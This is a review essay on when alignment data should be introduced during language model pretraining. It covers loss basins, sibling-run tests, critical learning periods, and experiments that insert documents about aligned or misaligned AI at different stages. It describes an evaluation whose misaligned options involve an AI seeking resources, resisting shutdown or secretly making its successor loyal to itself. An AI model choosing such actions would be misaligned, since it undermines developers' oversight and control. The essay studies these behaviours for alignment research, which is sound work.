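# Early commitment in language model pretraining and when alignment data has to act

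## Pretraining stages, data interventions and loss basins

Developers can influence how a large language model behaves by changing the text it trains on. They can remove documents about weapons, rewrite abusive ones, mark doubtful passages, or add stories in which AI systems act honestly. These changes can affect alignment, the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. A training run covers hundreds of billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and predicts), so developers must also decide when in the run to use the changed data.

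In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier work on safety in pretraining applied its interventions uniformly from the start. They suggest that data introduced late may change behaviour only superficially, so that further training easily removes the effect, while data introduced very early may hamper a model that has not yet learned basic linguistic structure. In OpenAI's March 2026 research post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the researchers say they chose a late insertion point because its risks are easier to manage, but acknowledge that earlier data might shape more lasting dispositions.

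Early basin commitment is the hypothesis that a neural network settles early in training into one region of possible solutions and stays there for the rest of training. If this were true of alignment-relevant behaviour, adding alignment data only at the end of training would be too late.

### The stages of a training run

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a training schedule for models with 6.9 billion parameters (also called weights, the numbers that training adjusts). In the first stage, pretraining, the models learned to predict each next token in 500 billion tokens of general web text. The loss measures how bad these predictions are, and training lowers it through many small changes to the weights.

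Midtraining followed, on 50 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues refreshed the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. They also changed the data to 25 billion tokens of long web documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality collection, and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. These two stages produced the base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had no dedicated training as an assistant.

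Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Here it began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations. The model made two passes over 2.15 million conversations, for about 4 billion tokens. Direct preference optimisation came next, using 270,000 pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer in each pair. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that succeed at a task.

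On this budget, midtraining takes up one eleventh of the base model's tokens, and supervised fine-tuning adds less than one per cent to the total. A developer who changes the data from the first token and dislikes the result has to repeat all 550 billion tokens, which took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours per model. A developer who changes only the midtraining data can restart from the weights saved at 500 billion tokens and repeat the last 50 billion.

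The terms for these stages are less settled than the schedule. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses the same token counts, 500 billion and then 50 billion, but calls the second stage annealing. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several annealing-style phases where others count one. *OctoThinker* (2025), a paper on preparing models for reinforcement learning, acknowledges in a footnote that "mid-training" has no precise or widely agreed definition and traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024.

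*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines midtraining as an intermediate phase, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that uses more specialised data but keeps some general text in the mixture. If the mixture contains no general text, the paper calls the phase continued pretraining. The experiment in OpenAI's post trained only on about 340 million tokens of documents about AI behaviour, so by this working definition it was continued pretraining, though the post uses another name. When two results about "midtraining" seem to conflict, the first thing to check is whether they concern the same procedure.

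### Five changes to the data

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes filtering as a change to the training objective. A scoring function rates each document, and the objective includes only documents whose average score is above a threshold. In practice, the developer discards the low-scoring documents and repeats some of the rest to fill the token budget.

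O'Brien and colleagues wanted their models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and they filtered the training data in two steps to save computation. They first used a language model to list key terms from some 24,000 specialist documents. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than nine in ten, were kept without further checks, and a small classifier assessed the content of the rest. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Tice and colleagues used a similar blocklist to filter discussion of AI itself, on the theory that a model trained on a lot of text about treacherous AI may come to behave the same way.

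Rewriting keeps the information in a text but changes how it is presented. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite unsafe passages with an explanation of what is harmful about them. In their example, a bare web page showing a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful. They also used text with the two worst scores as material for dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and gives a reason.

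Conditional training leaves the undesirable text in place and labels it. Korbak and colleagues put a marker before every segment of a document (a sentence, or a line of computer code), one marker for segments that score above the threshold and another for those below it. The model then learns to predict markers and text together. If $x^1, x^2, \dots, x^n$ are the segments and $c^1, c^2, \dots, c^n$ their markers, the quantity to maximise is

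$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the sequence. When the model is in use, the developer starts each output with the marker for good text, and the model continues as such text would continue.

Maini and colleagues label only the harmful passages, inserting a warning tag at random points within them. While the model writes, a search procedure named SafeBeam follows several candidate continuations at once and drops those that make the tag a likely next token. Whether a label is used to steer the model toward the labelled kind of text or away from it, the method works only as long as the model retains the association between label and text, so anything that happens to the model between the labelled data and the moment of use can affect it.

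Alignment documents are texts, usually synthetic, about AI systems that behave well. Adding them to the training data is meant to change what Tice and colleagues call the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as an AI assistant. The team had language models write news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned option for stated reasons. A parallel set showed AIs choosing badly. In the main experiment, one set or the other made up about 1% of the training tokens.

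In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents that discuss the developer's written statement of how its model should behave. They trained on these between pretraining and fine-tuning on example conversations, reasoning that examples show a model what to do but not which principle to learn from them. Anthropic has trained its Claude models on documents about their constitution, a similar statement, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs.

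The fifth change is to order the data, which can apply to any of the others. Machine learning researchers usually call this a curriculum. According to Liu and colleagues, the term first meant a progression from easier or narrower examples to harder or more varied ones, and now covers any deliberate ordering. Midtraining is a coarse curriculum. Sam and colleagues built a finer one for safety, with a budget of 600 billion tokens. Their models began on text free of harmful content. They added the rewritten passages, refusals and warning tags from the start for one model, after 20% of the tokens (120 billion) for another and after 60% (360 billion) for a third. A fourth model never received them.

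### Loss barriers, basins and sibling runs

The claim that training commits early comes from the geometry of neural networks. A model with 6.9 billion weights is a single point in a space of 6.9 billion dimensions, and training moves that point towards places where the loss is low. Two trained models of the same design are two points in the same space. Each point on the straight line between them is also a network, made by mixing their weights in some proportion. At the midpoint, each weight is the mean of the corresponding weights in the two models. A network on this line can be useless even when both trained models are good.

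The loss barrier measures how much worse the networks on the line are than their ends would lead one to expect. For networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and loss $L$, it is

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_A)-\alpha L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss of the blended network when a fraction $\alpha$ of the blend comes from $\theta_B$. The other two terms subtract the average of the two end losses, weighted in the same proportion.

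Suppose the two endpoint networks have losses of 2.00 and 2.02, and the excess over linear interpolation is greatest at the midpoint, where the interpolated loss is 2.01. If the averaged network has a loss of 2.015, the barrier is 0.005 and the network is practically as good as the endpoints. If its loss is 2.60, the barrier is 2.60 − 2.01 = 0.59. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is then about 13, which is equivalent to a choice among 13 equally likely options at each token, compared with seven or eight for the endpoints.

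*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), instead subtracts the plain average of the two end losses and restricts the definition to networks whose losses are about equal. Without that restriction, two networks with losses of 2 and 3 would have a barrier of 0.5 even if the loss rose evenly between them, with no hump.

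Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier along the straight line between them is close to zero. A basin is a low-loss region of weight space within which networks are connected in this way. The definition requires straight lines because curved paths of low loss join many pairs of networks that have a high barrier between them. If curved paths counted, most solutions might belong to a single basin.

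How close to zero is close enough remains a convention. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, who measured the rise in classification errors instead of the loss, accepted anything under two percentage points. Their paper introduced the test on which the idea of early commitment rests, and standard image-recognition networks pass it early in training. The test compares sibling runs, training runs that share a trajectory up to some checkpoint and then continue separately:

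1. Train a network from random initial weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end of the run on the same data, but shuffle the data differently for each.
4. Evaluate networks along the straight line between the two finished copies (Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced points) and compute the barrier.
5. Repeat with other values of k, and look for the earliest one at which the barrier all but vanishes.

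If k is the last training step, the siblings are identical and the barrier is zero, so passing the test is informative only when k is well before the end of training. A later split also gives the siblings less time to drift apart. To control for this, Frankle and colleagues ran a version in which both siblings train for the full length of a run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted.

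Kwok and colleagues change the third step. They make one small change to the weights of one copy at the split, then train both copies on the same data in the same order. This isolates the effect of a disturbance at one moment, whereas different shuffles keep disturbing the copies until training ends.

### From a fixed basin to a deadline for data

The argument that would oblige developers to act early has three premises and a conclusion:

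1. Early training fixes the basin in which the run will end.
2. That basin determines the behaviour of interest, for instance whether the model refuses dangerous requests.
3. Later data cannot move the model out of the basin.
4. Late interventions therefore only refine what early training has already settled.

The sibling test bears directly on the first premise but much less on the other two. A barrier is measured in loss, usually averaged over a large body of text, and a model's answers to a few thousand delicate questions may hardly affect that average. The siblings are also trained on the same documents in different orders, whereas filtering or adding alignment documents changes the documents themselves. A run that is unaffected by shuffling might still be changed by new documents, so the third premise needs separate evidence even where the first is secure.

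Three views of timing differ on which of these premises hold. On the view that early training decides the outcome, all three hold at least roughly, and the developer's decisive choices come near the start. Those who think late data is enough can accept the first premise but reject the conclusion. If a short stage of well-chosen documents near the end of training changes how a model behaves, then either the model has left its basin, contrary to the third premise, or its behaviour has changed within the basin, contrary to the second. A behavioural test alone cannot show which happened, though a developer may not care. On the view that the best time depends on the goal, the second and third premises are open questions to settle separately for each behaviour and method. The argument could then succeed for knowledge that a filter keeps out of the training data and fail for a habit of refusal.

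## The case that early training decides

The more defensible version of the view that early training decides is that it determines a language model's region of weight space and builds the basic features on which later learning relies, while most later training refines the result. This version does not require the extreme claim that later documents teach the model nothing. It does imply that a developer who adds alignment documents at the end of pretraining would get a different model from one who adds the same documents at the start, and that adding more of them at the end would not remove the difference.

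Some researchers test this claim by measuring loss barriers between networks that share their early training. Others give a network certain data only at the start and check what remains of the effect after much more training.

### How soon image networks settle

The original result comes from Frankle and colleagues' sibling test. Two copies of an image-recognition network tend to finish in separate basins if they part at the very start of training, but they finish in the same basin if they part after a short unstable period. Kwok and colleagues, summarising this and related work, place the change after the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated the test in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, using ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection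 of small photographs in ten classes. The barrier between the copies fell rapidly as they moved the split later, and it was gone well before training converged.

For their version of the test, with a single disturbance in place of reshuffled data, Kwok and colleagues made training fully deterministic. They confirmed that two undisturbed copies end with exactly the same weights, then trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps and changed one copy once, at a chosen step $t$:

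$$\theta'_t = \theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$, $\varepsilon$ is the direction of the change, and $\sigma$ is its size relative to the network's initial weights, so $\sigma = 0.01$ means a change of about 1%. The team changed the weights either in the direction of an extra training step on a random batch of images, which is where ordinary training noise would push the network, or by random noise spread over all directions.

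At the start of training, a change with $\sigma = 0.0001$ was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks. The researchers then changed fewer and fewer weights, and even changing a single weight sent the two copies into different basins. A change that small is well below the rounding noise that computing hardware introduces by itself, so two runs with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order could end up in different basins on ordinary machines.

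The same changes had much less effect when they came just 0.5% of the way through the run, at about step 125. The network was then still in warm-up, the first 2% of the run, when the learning rate rises to its full value. By the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale left any barrier.

This is the best evidence for early commitment in any kind of network, but it does not identify a single moment when the network commits. Resistance to disturbance kept rising throughout training, so whether a network counts as committed at a given step depends on the strength of the disturbance. Adding a billion tokens of a new kind of document would push the network in a consistent direction over many steps, and could disturb it far more than altering one weight. Kwok and colleagues also found that the direction of the change mattered more later in training, and they caution that results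 from shuffling noise may not apply to other disturbances.

If changing one weight early in training can decide which basin a model ends up in, the choice of basin is close to accidental, which is a further problem for anyone trying to steer the model at that stage. To control the outcome rather than just change it, an early data intervention would have to push runs reliably towards basins with the desired behaviour, despite other chance differences between runs. The butterfly experiments tested only arbitrary changes, so they don't show whether this is possible.

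Kwok and colleagues also tested whether the different basins contain the same network with its neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so two functionally identical networks can lie far apart in weight space with a high barrier between them. The researchers used a matching algorithm that reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, but the barriers did not fall. They concede that a better, more compute-intensive matching method might still lower the barriers, but consider this unlikely because the same algorithm does lower barriers somewhat between networks with different initial weights.

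Pairs of finished networks with higher barriers between them also tended to process the same images more differently, as measured by their internal activations. The case for early training depends on a result like this, because developers would have no reason to care which basin a model ended up in if all basins were functionally identical. Models in different basins can also generalise differently, but a difference in image features is far from showing that language models would differ in whether they refuse a dangerous request.

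The instability at the start is hard to remove. A wider, shallower network was more stable, and so was a network with a warm-up ten times as long, but combining the two reduced the barriers without eliminating them. The paper's main text associates larger batches with more stability and weight decay (a technique that keeps weights small) with less, but its appendix reports the opposite in both cases. These results therefore can't support a recommendation about using either setting to make a network commit sooner.

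### Why a network might stay where it is

Early commitment also requires that later training keep the network in place. This is puzzling when the barrier between two solutions is low, because a nearly flat loss doesn't stop a network from drifting from one to the other. Di Carlo and colleagues propose that the noise of training confines it. Each step uses only a small batch of examples, so the weights jitter around their average path. Where the loss surface is sharply curved, even small movements of the weights raise the loss steeply, so over many steps the jittering network drifts towards flatter places. The researchers call a stretch of high curvature between two solutions an entropic barrier.

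They illustrate the mechanism with a particle in a valley whose loss is

$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2.$$

The valley floor runs along $x=0$, where the loss is zero at every value of $y$, and $g(y)$ sets the steepness of the walls at that point. Noise of strength $T$ keeps knocking the particle off the floor, and the average of $x^2$ settles at $T/g(y)$. If the jitter in $x$ is much faster than the movement along the valley, one can average over it, and the particle then moves along $y$ as though on a slope

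$$V_{\text{eff}}(y)\propto T\ln g(y).$$

This slope pushes the particle towards small $g$, where the valley is wide, even though the floor is level. Without noise, $T$ is zero and the push disappears. In network training, $T$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

In real networks, the researchers first looked at curved low-loss paths between independently trained solutions. The curvature of the loss rose along the interior of these paths, although the loss itself stayed low. When they placed a network on such a path and trained it while keeping it on the path, it drifted back towards the nearest end, even along one stretch where the loss was rising. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise drives it.

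They then measured loss and curvature along the straight line between siblings. The loss varied more along the line when the siblings had split early. After later splits, the loss barrier had mostly disappeared, but a bump in curvature remained. ResNet-110, a deeper network, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

This result only partly supports the early view. It gives a reason why later training would leave a network where early training put it, even without a loss barrier. But it also implies that sibling networks in the same basin, by the usual loss test, can still settle in separate parts of it, so some of the outcome is decided later than that test suggests. Di Carlo and colleagues also describe crossing an entropic barrier as extremely unlikely, but not impossible, during training on the same data. Their experiments do not cover a change of data,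 which would reshape the loss surface itself.

### The evidence from language models

The experiments so far used small image networks. For language models, much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) retrained RoBERTa-base from scratch. RoBERTa is an encoder, which learns to fill in missing words and which researchers usually adapt to one task at a time. The team made two copies of each of a series of pretraining checkpoints, added different random noise to each copy's weights, and fine-tuned both on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

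When the two copies were fine-tuned from very early pretraining checkpoints, performance dropped along the straight line between them. The drop was gone after about 6,250 pretraining steps. Qin and colleagues estimate that reaching that point took almost 5% of the computation used to pretrain the original BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor. They conclude that good connectivity appears early, although they set no numerical threshold for "good".

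Some of their other experiments bear on whether new data can push a model out of its basin. They split the MNLI training data into two halves and fine-tuned one copy of T5-base, a fully pretrained model, on each half. The two copies were well connected, so connectivity required only the same kind of documents, not the same ones. Copies trained on MNLI and on ANLI, a second dataset for the same task, also had no region of poor performance between them. Each copy was better on its own dataset, and performance changed almost steadily along the line between them.

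When the data differed more, Qin and colleagues describe the two solutions as disconnected. One RoBERTa copy learned MNLI, the other learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and each performed close to chance on the other's task. Longer pretraining narrowed the separation. When both copies started from a checkpoint at 60,000 steps, they found no point on the line between the two solutions where performance was poor on both tasks. This fits the idea that pretraining leads to one broad region from which the solutions to many tasks are within reach. It also means that a model can acquire quite different abilities without leaving that region, which weakens the argument that a model whose region is fixed also has fixed behaviour.

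Kwok and colleagues also ran their perturbation test on fine-tuning, with less consistent results. Image networks became more stable with longer pretraining. When a larger network, ResNet-50, was fine-tuned from a late checkpoint, even perturbations of 1% of the initial scale left barriers of at most about 0.01. From a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers resembled those of ordinary training from random weights.

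For language models, longer pretraining sometimes reduced stability instead. The team fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT, from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps on five language tasks. On two of these, QNLI and RTE, the fully pretrained checkpoint produced the largest barriers. The team also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a decoder, which predicts the next token, on grade-school mathematics problems, using checkpoints from 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens into pretraining. Longer pretraining could again reduce stability.

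Kwok and colleagues speculate that a model may overfit its pretraining data and become brittle when the data changes, but they did not test this. The explanation is plausible for MultiBERT, which went through its pretraining data about 100 times.

These findings are compatible with early commitment during pretraining. The barriers are in the loss on a fine-tuning task, and a model could be firmly settled with respect to its pretraining loss while several basins remain available for the new task. But the findings are a problem for a developer who wants to rely on commitment, because an assistant goes through post-training before anyone uses it. If small disturbances at the start of fine-tuning can still send copies of a long-pretrained model into different basins, part of the outcome is still undecided when pretraining ends.

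In *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training*, a paper about saving computation, Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of several recent checkpoints and compared the result with the original run. Averaging helps only if loss is low between the checkpoints, so an improvement from averaging is a hint of connectivity. For Pythia-1B, a publicly available decoder with a billion parameters, averaging began to help at about step 8,000, some 17 billion tokens into pretraining and about 6% of the way through the 141,000 steps that the paper covers.

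Sanyal and colleagues tested linear connectivity directly on three pairs of checkpoints from the same Pythia-1B run, evaluating six points on the line between each pair, including the ends. They found a barrier between the checkpoints from steps 2,000 and 20,000, but none in the other two pairs. From this, they infer that connectivity arrives "quite early" and lasts until the end of training. They did not measure exactly when it arrives, so their results do not establish that it happens at step 8,000. They add that the transition at step 8,000 may not occur in every Pythia model.

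Even a complete series of such measurements would be weaker evidence than a sibling test. Two checkpoints of one run lie on a single path, so a straight low-loss line between them shows that this particular continuation stayed in a connected region, but not where another continuation would have gone. Two siblings can each be connected to their common ancestor and still have a high barrier between them, just as two arms of a forked valley can both lead back to the fork over low ground but have a ridge between them.

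The inference also fails in the other direction. If the low-loss region curves, the straight line between two checkpoints can cross higher loss even if every run continued from the first checkpoint would have followed the same curve. The barrier between steps 2,000 and 20,000 of Pythia-1B is therefore compatible with a run that had committed by step 2,000 and followed a curved path afterwards.

A sibling test during the pretraining of a billion-parameter decoder would be a more direct experiment. Sanyal and colleagues did not run one, and in the OLMo-1B experiment the copies are trained separately only once fine-tuning begins. The compute required does not by itself rule out such a test at this scale. Sanyal and colleagues reproduce figures from Pythia's developers showing that one full run of Pythia-1B takes 4,830 GPU-hours. Two continuations from a very early split would therefore take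 fewer than 10,000. Without such a test, the claim that decoders of this size commit early in pretraining depends on extrapolation from image networks and fine-tuned encoders, with some support from the Pythia checkpoints.

### What early-only exposure leaves behind

Barriers show where networks end up, but developers care about what networks do. A more direct test of the early view is to expose a network to something only at the start of training and look for effects much later.

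The classic experiment of this kind is *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2019). In biology, a critical period is a window early in life when experience has a lasting influence on development. Networks first trained on blurred images remained less accurate at classification after the blur was removed, while networks first trained on upside-down images had no lasting deficit. Blurring removes fine detail and turning an image upside down does not, so the contrast suggests that the lasting damage was to the detection of fine visual features rather than the recognition of particular objects.

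Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) draw on that contrast in *Lost but not erased*, a study of speech recognition models. They wanted to imitate children adopted into another country, who typically lose their first language but keep some sensitivity to its sounds. Their models learned to transcribe one language for about 8,400 updates, long enough for basic proficiency, and then switched abruptly to another. The languages were French, German and English.

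Models trained on German and then French lost almost all their German, as measured by how accurately they predicted the next piece of a transcript. Their German accuracy fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates, close to the 25.4% scored by a model that received scrambled input in place of the real audio representation. Their French accuracy ended at 93.6%, against 93.7% for models trained only on French.

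The researchers then compared how the models internally arrange the same German recordings. In the lowest four of twelve layers, models switched from German to French remained more similar to German models than purely French models were. This excess similarity shrank after the switch, levelled off at around 15,000 updates, and averaged 8.3% over the last 5,000 (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%). The higher layers had almost none. Models switched from English to French also had an average excess similarity of 6.3%, so part of the effect reflects exposure to a Germanic language rather than to German in particular.

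The traces also affected relearning. When the team retrained models on the lost language, those with early exposure learned it 14% faster than those without. They kept an advantage over models with early exposure to a related language, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never switched. In this experiment, the models quickly lost the skill, but the low-level trace remained stable throughout the measurements. A longer run might still erode it, but its levelling off is stronger evidence of permanence than a slow decline would have been.

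Plantinga and colleagues attribute the pattern to how networks build complex features from simple ones. Changing a low-level feature partway through training would disrupt everything computed from it, so training tends to preserve it. Less depends on a high-level category, so it is easier to change. This gives the early view a mechanism but limits how far it applies to alignment. If a disposition to refuse or to be honest is a high-level feature, it should be among the easier things for later training to overwrite. Extending the result to alignment would require arguing that early data shapes something more basic, such as the concepts a model uses to represent harm or the behaviour of AI systems.

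The trace nearly doubled in strength as initial training grew from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, peaked between about 5,000 and 6,700, and then declined slightly with further training. Three of the four language pairs tested followed this pattern. The exception was English to French, where longer initial training continued to strengthen the trace.

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to language model pretraining. They briefly trained small language models on sequences with no linguistic content. Each sequence listed operations on a stack, a form of memory in which the last item in is the first out, and the model had to predict the stack's final contents. This training added only about 1% to the pretraining tokens.

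After ordinary language pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions that require several facts in succession. In the best case, a 135-million-parameter model with the stack training scored 3.9 F1 points higher on the MuSiQue benchmark than one without it. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The gains came mainly on questions where each step depends on the previous answer.

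The team then inserted the same stack training after 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the language tokens. The gain was largest when the stack data came first and smaller at the intermediate points. There was no average gain when it came last, even with the best learning rate they tried. They also trained a much smaller network on an artificial task of following chains of links. Early stack training helped it learn four-step chains faster, while late stack training left its final accuracy below that of a network trained only on language.

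Of the experiments on early-only exposure, this one matches the early view most closely, because the same data has different effects at different times. It is also an example of a change in ability that a loss-based measurement, such as a barrier, could miss. At 135 million parameters, models with and without the stack training had almost the same language-modelling loss, and at 360 million the stack-trained model had slightly higher loss.

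The benefit also depended on details other than timing. Replacing the stack with a queue, where the first item in is the first out, eliminated it. Three further doses during pretraining improved results on two benchmarks but worsened them on MuSiQue. These results don't show that good data of any kind should come early, or that repeating it will help.

Late exposure may have failed because the model had lost the ability to absorb the new structure, as the early view holds. But the block of stack operations immediately before fine-tuning may also have disturbed language features that the model needed to answer questions. The drop below the language-only baseline on the chain task is consistent with this second explanation.

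Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned models from successive checkpoints of language pretraining and found an advantage for early stack training at every one, up to 2.69 billion tokens. That is long compared with the stack phase but only 20 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B trained on thousands of tokens per parameter. The researchers cite related work in which the benefits of abstract training persisted at about 400 tokens per parameter, still far short of OLMo-1B's total. Their result shows that the effect outlasts billions of tokens of other data, but not whether it is permanent or slow to fade. It is also unclear whether alignment documents would follow the same timetable, since they resemble ordinary training text far more than stack operations do and strongly change base models even when developers add them late.

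## The case that late data is enough

Researchers who favour late data can accept that early training builds lasting features. They think a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens already has concepts of honesty, deception and AI assistants, so a modest number of documents can then change how it predicts an AI will behave. The main evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who trained otherwise matched models on the same kind of documents at different stages.

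### What aligned documents do to a base model

To measure misalignment, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, and the misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for instance by gaining it resources or preventing its shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' written specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Small models' answers depend heavily on a question's wording and the order of its options, so the researchers averaged over eight formats, which combined four wordings with both option orders. In every format, they told the base models that they were an AI.

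Claude drew 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The team generated training documents only for the first set. Each question in that set got an average of about 2,800 documents with the aligned choice and 2,800 with the misaligned choice, for a total of nearly 15 million documents and 11 billion tokens. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

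The baseline model, trained on ordinary data, chose the misaligned action on 44.7% of the article questions and 39.6% of the textbook questions. When aligned documents made up about 1% of the data throughout training, these rates fell to 9.2% and 5.9%. Filtering out discussion of AI had a smaller effect, lowering the rates to 30.9% and 21.7%; the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Combining the filter with aligned documents gave rates of 4.2% and 4.0%, so the filter added little to the effect of the documents. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate on article questions to 50.8% but barely changed the rate on textbook questions, which was 40.1%.

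Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering is weak because a filtered model has read almost nothing about AI systems faced with a bad option, so it has little to guide it. Their aligned documents, by contrast, often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

The textbook result rules out simple memorisation of answers, but the two sets of questions have the same author and form, and similar concerns. The team also tried two collections of fiction during midtraining, one of them 881 million tokens of public-domain stories rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. Both did much worse than the targeted documents, and the researchers acknowledge that the main reason may be that the targeted documents resemble the test questions. On a standard personality test, the aligned documents hardly changed the models' scores for traits such as agreeableness. The documents may therefore have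 taught the models how an AI chooses in certain kinds of dilemmas rather than a general disposition to behave well.

### Moving the documents to the end

To study timing, the team trained one model on alignment documents throughout, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. A second model received only the 500 million in midtraining, which was the last 9% of the run. A third had ordinary pretraining and midtraining, then trained on one billion more tokens, half alignment documents and half repeated midtraining data. This continuation was less than 0.2% of the whole run, but it restarted the learning rate at three quarters of its original peak. The team also trained three models on the same schedules with documents about misaligned AI, and gave all the models identical post-training.

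The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions. In the results after post-training, "instructions only" means the prompt contained only instructions on how to answer, and "HHH prompt" means it also instructed the model to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Documents added | Base model | Post-trained, instructions only | Post-trained, HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
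| None | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned, final continuation | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned, final continuation | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

In the base models, both aligned and misaligned documents had a larger effect when they were inserted later. A final billion tokens, half of them aligned documents, almost eliminated misaligned choices, and the same quantity of misaligned documents raised the share of misaligned choices to nearly three in four. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's expectations about AI behaviour are fixed by the time it has been trained on 550 billion tokens.

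After post-training, the advantage of late insertion disappears. With instructions only, the rate is 13.2% for documents throughout and 15.2% for documents in the final continuation, and with the HHH prompt the two are practically equal. Since the continuation used about a tenth as many alignment tokens, this is the study's best support for the late view. Midtraining alone did worse. With the HHH prompt, it achieved about four fifths of the reduction from documents throughout, which fits Tice and colleagues' statement that it captures most of the benefit. With instructions only, it achieved about half, and on the textbook questions less than half (21.6%, against 29.2% for the baseline and 9.6% for documents throughout).

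The late models also lost more of their gains in post-training. The fairest comparison uses the prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to the base models' prompt. With it, misalignment rose from 9.2% to 12.4% in the model with documents throughout, from 6.0% to 20.2% in the midtraining model, and from 0.9% to 14.4% in the continuation model. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to a mismatch in content, since their post-training safety data covered users' misuse of the model and not deception or power-seeking by the model. That may explain why misalignment rose, but not why it rose more in the late models, since all the models had the same post-training data.

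*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes training Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion after its main pretraining, cites the study for the opposite lesson. It treats late placement as somewhat less effective and its own results as a possible lower bound. The table supports both readings, one through the base models and the other through the post-trained ones. The ranking is also not entirely stable. When Tice and colleagues started from filtered data, the final continuation gave the lowest rate with instructions only, 11.9% against 15.6% for documents throughout, but documents throughout remained best with the other three prompts.

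The results for misaligned documents are odder. When they were spread throughout training, the post-trained model was *less* misaligned than the baseline, at 26.9% against 34.9% with instructions only. When they were added in midtraining or the final continuation, misalignment rose by about ten points, and the increase persisted after post-training. The researchers point to related work in which early exposure to undesirable text made the behaviour easier to target in post-training. The misalignment rate of the model with misaligned documents throughout also dropped sharply within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of such documents stayed the same. The researchers have no clear explanation for this drop.

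The two models in each pair of "throughout" and "midtraining only" rows had the same midtraining data and differed only in whether they had been trained on 5 billion tokens of such documents beforehand. After post-training with instructions only, the earlier training lowered misalignment by 11 points when the documents showed aligned AI, and by almost 18 when they showed misaligned AI. Perhaps a model trained for longer on text about AI dilemmas responds better to post-training whichever way those texts end. With one run of each kind, this is only a conjecture, but it would mean that early documents have an effect that the same documents in midtraining do not. Dose and recency also differ between the schedules, so the study does not isolate the effect of timing.

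### Costs, limits and objections

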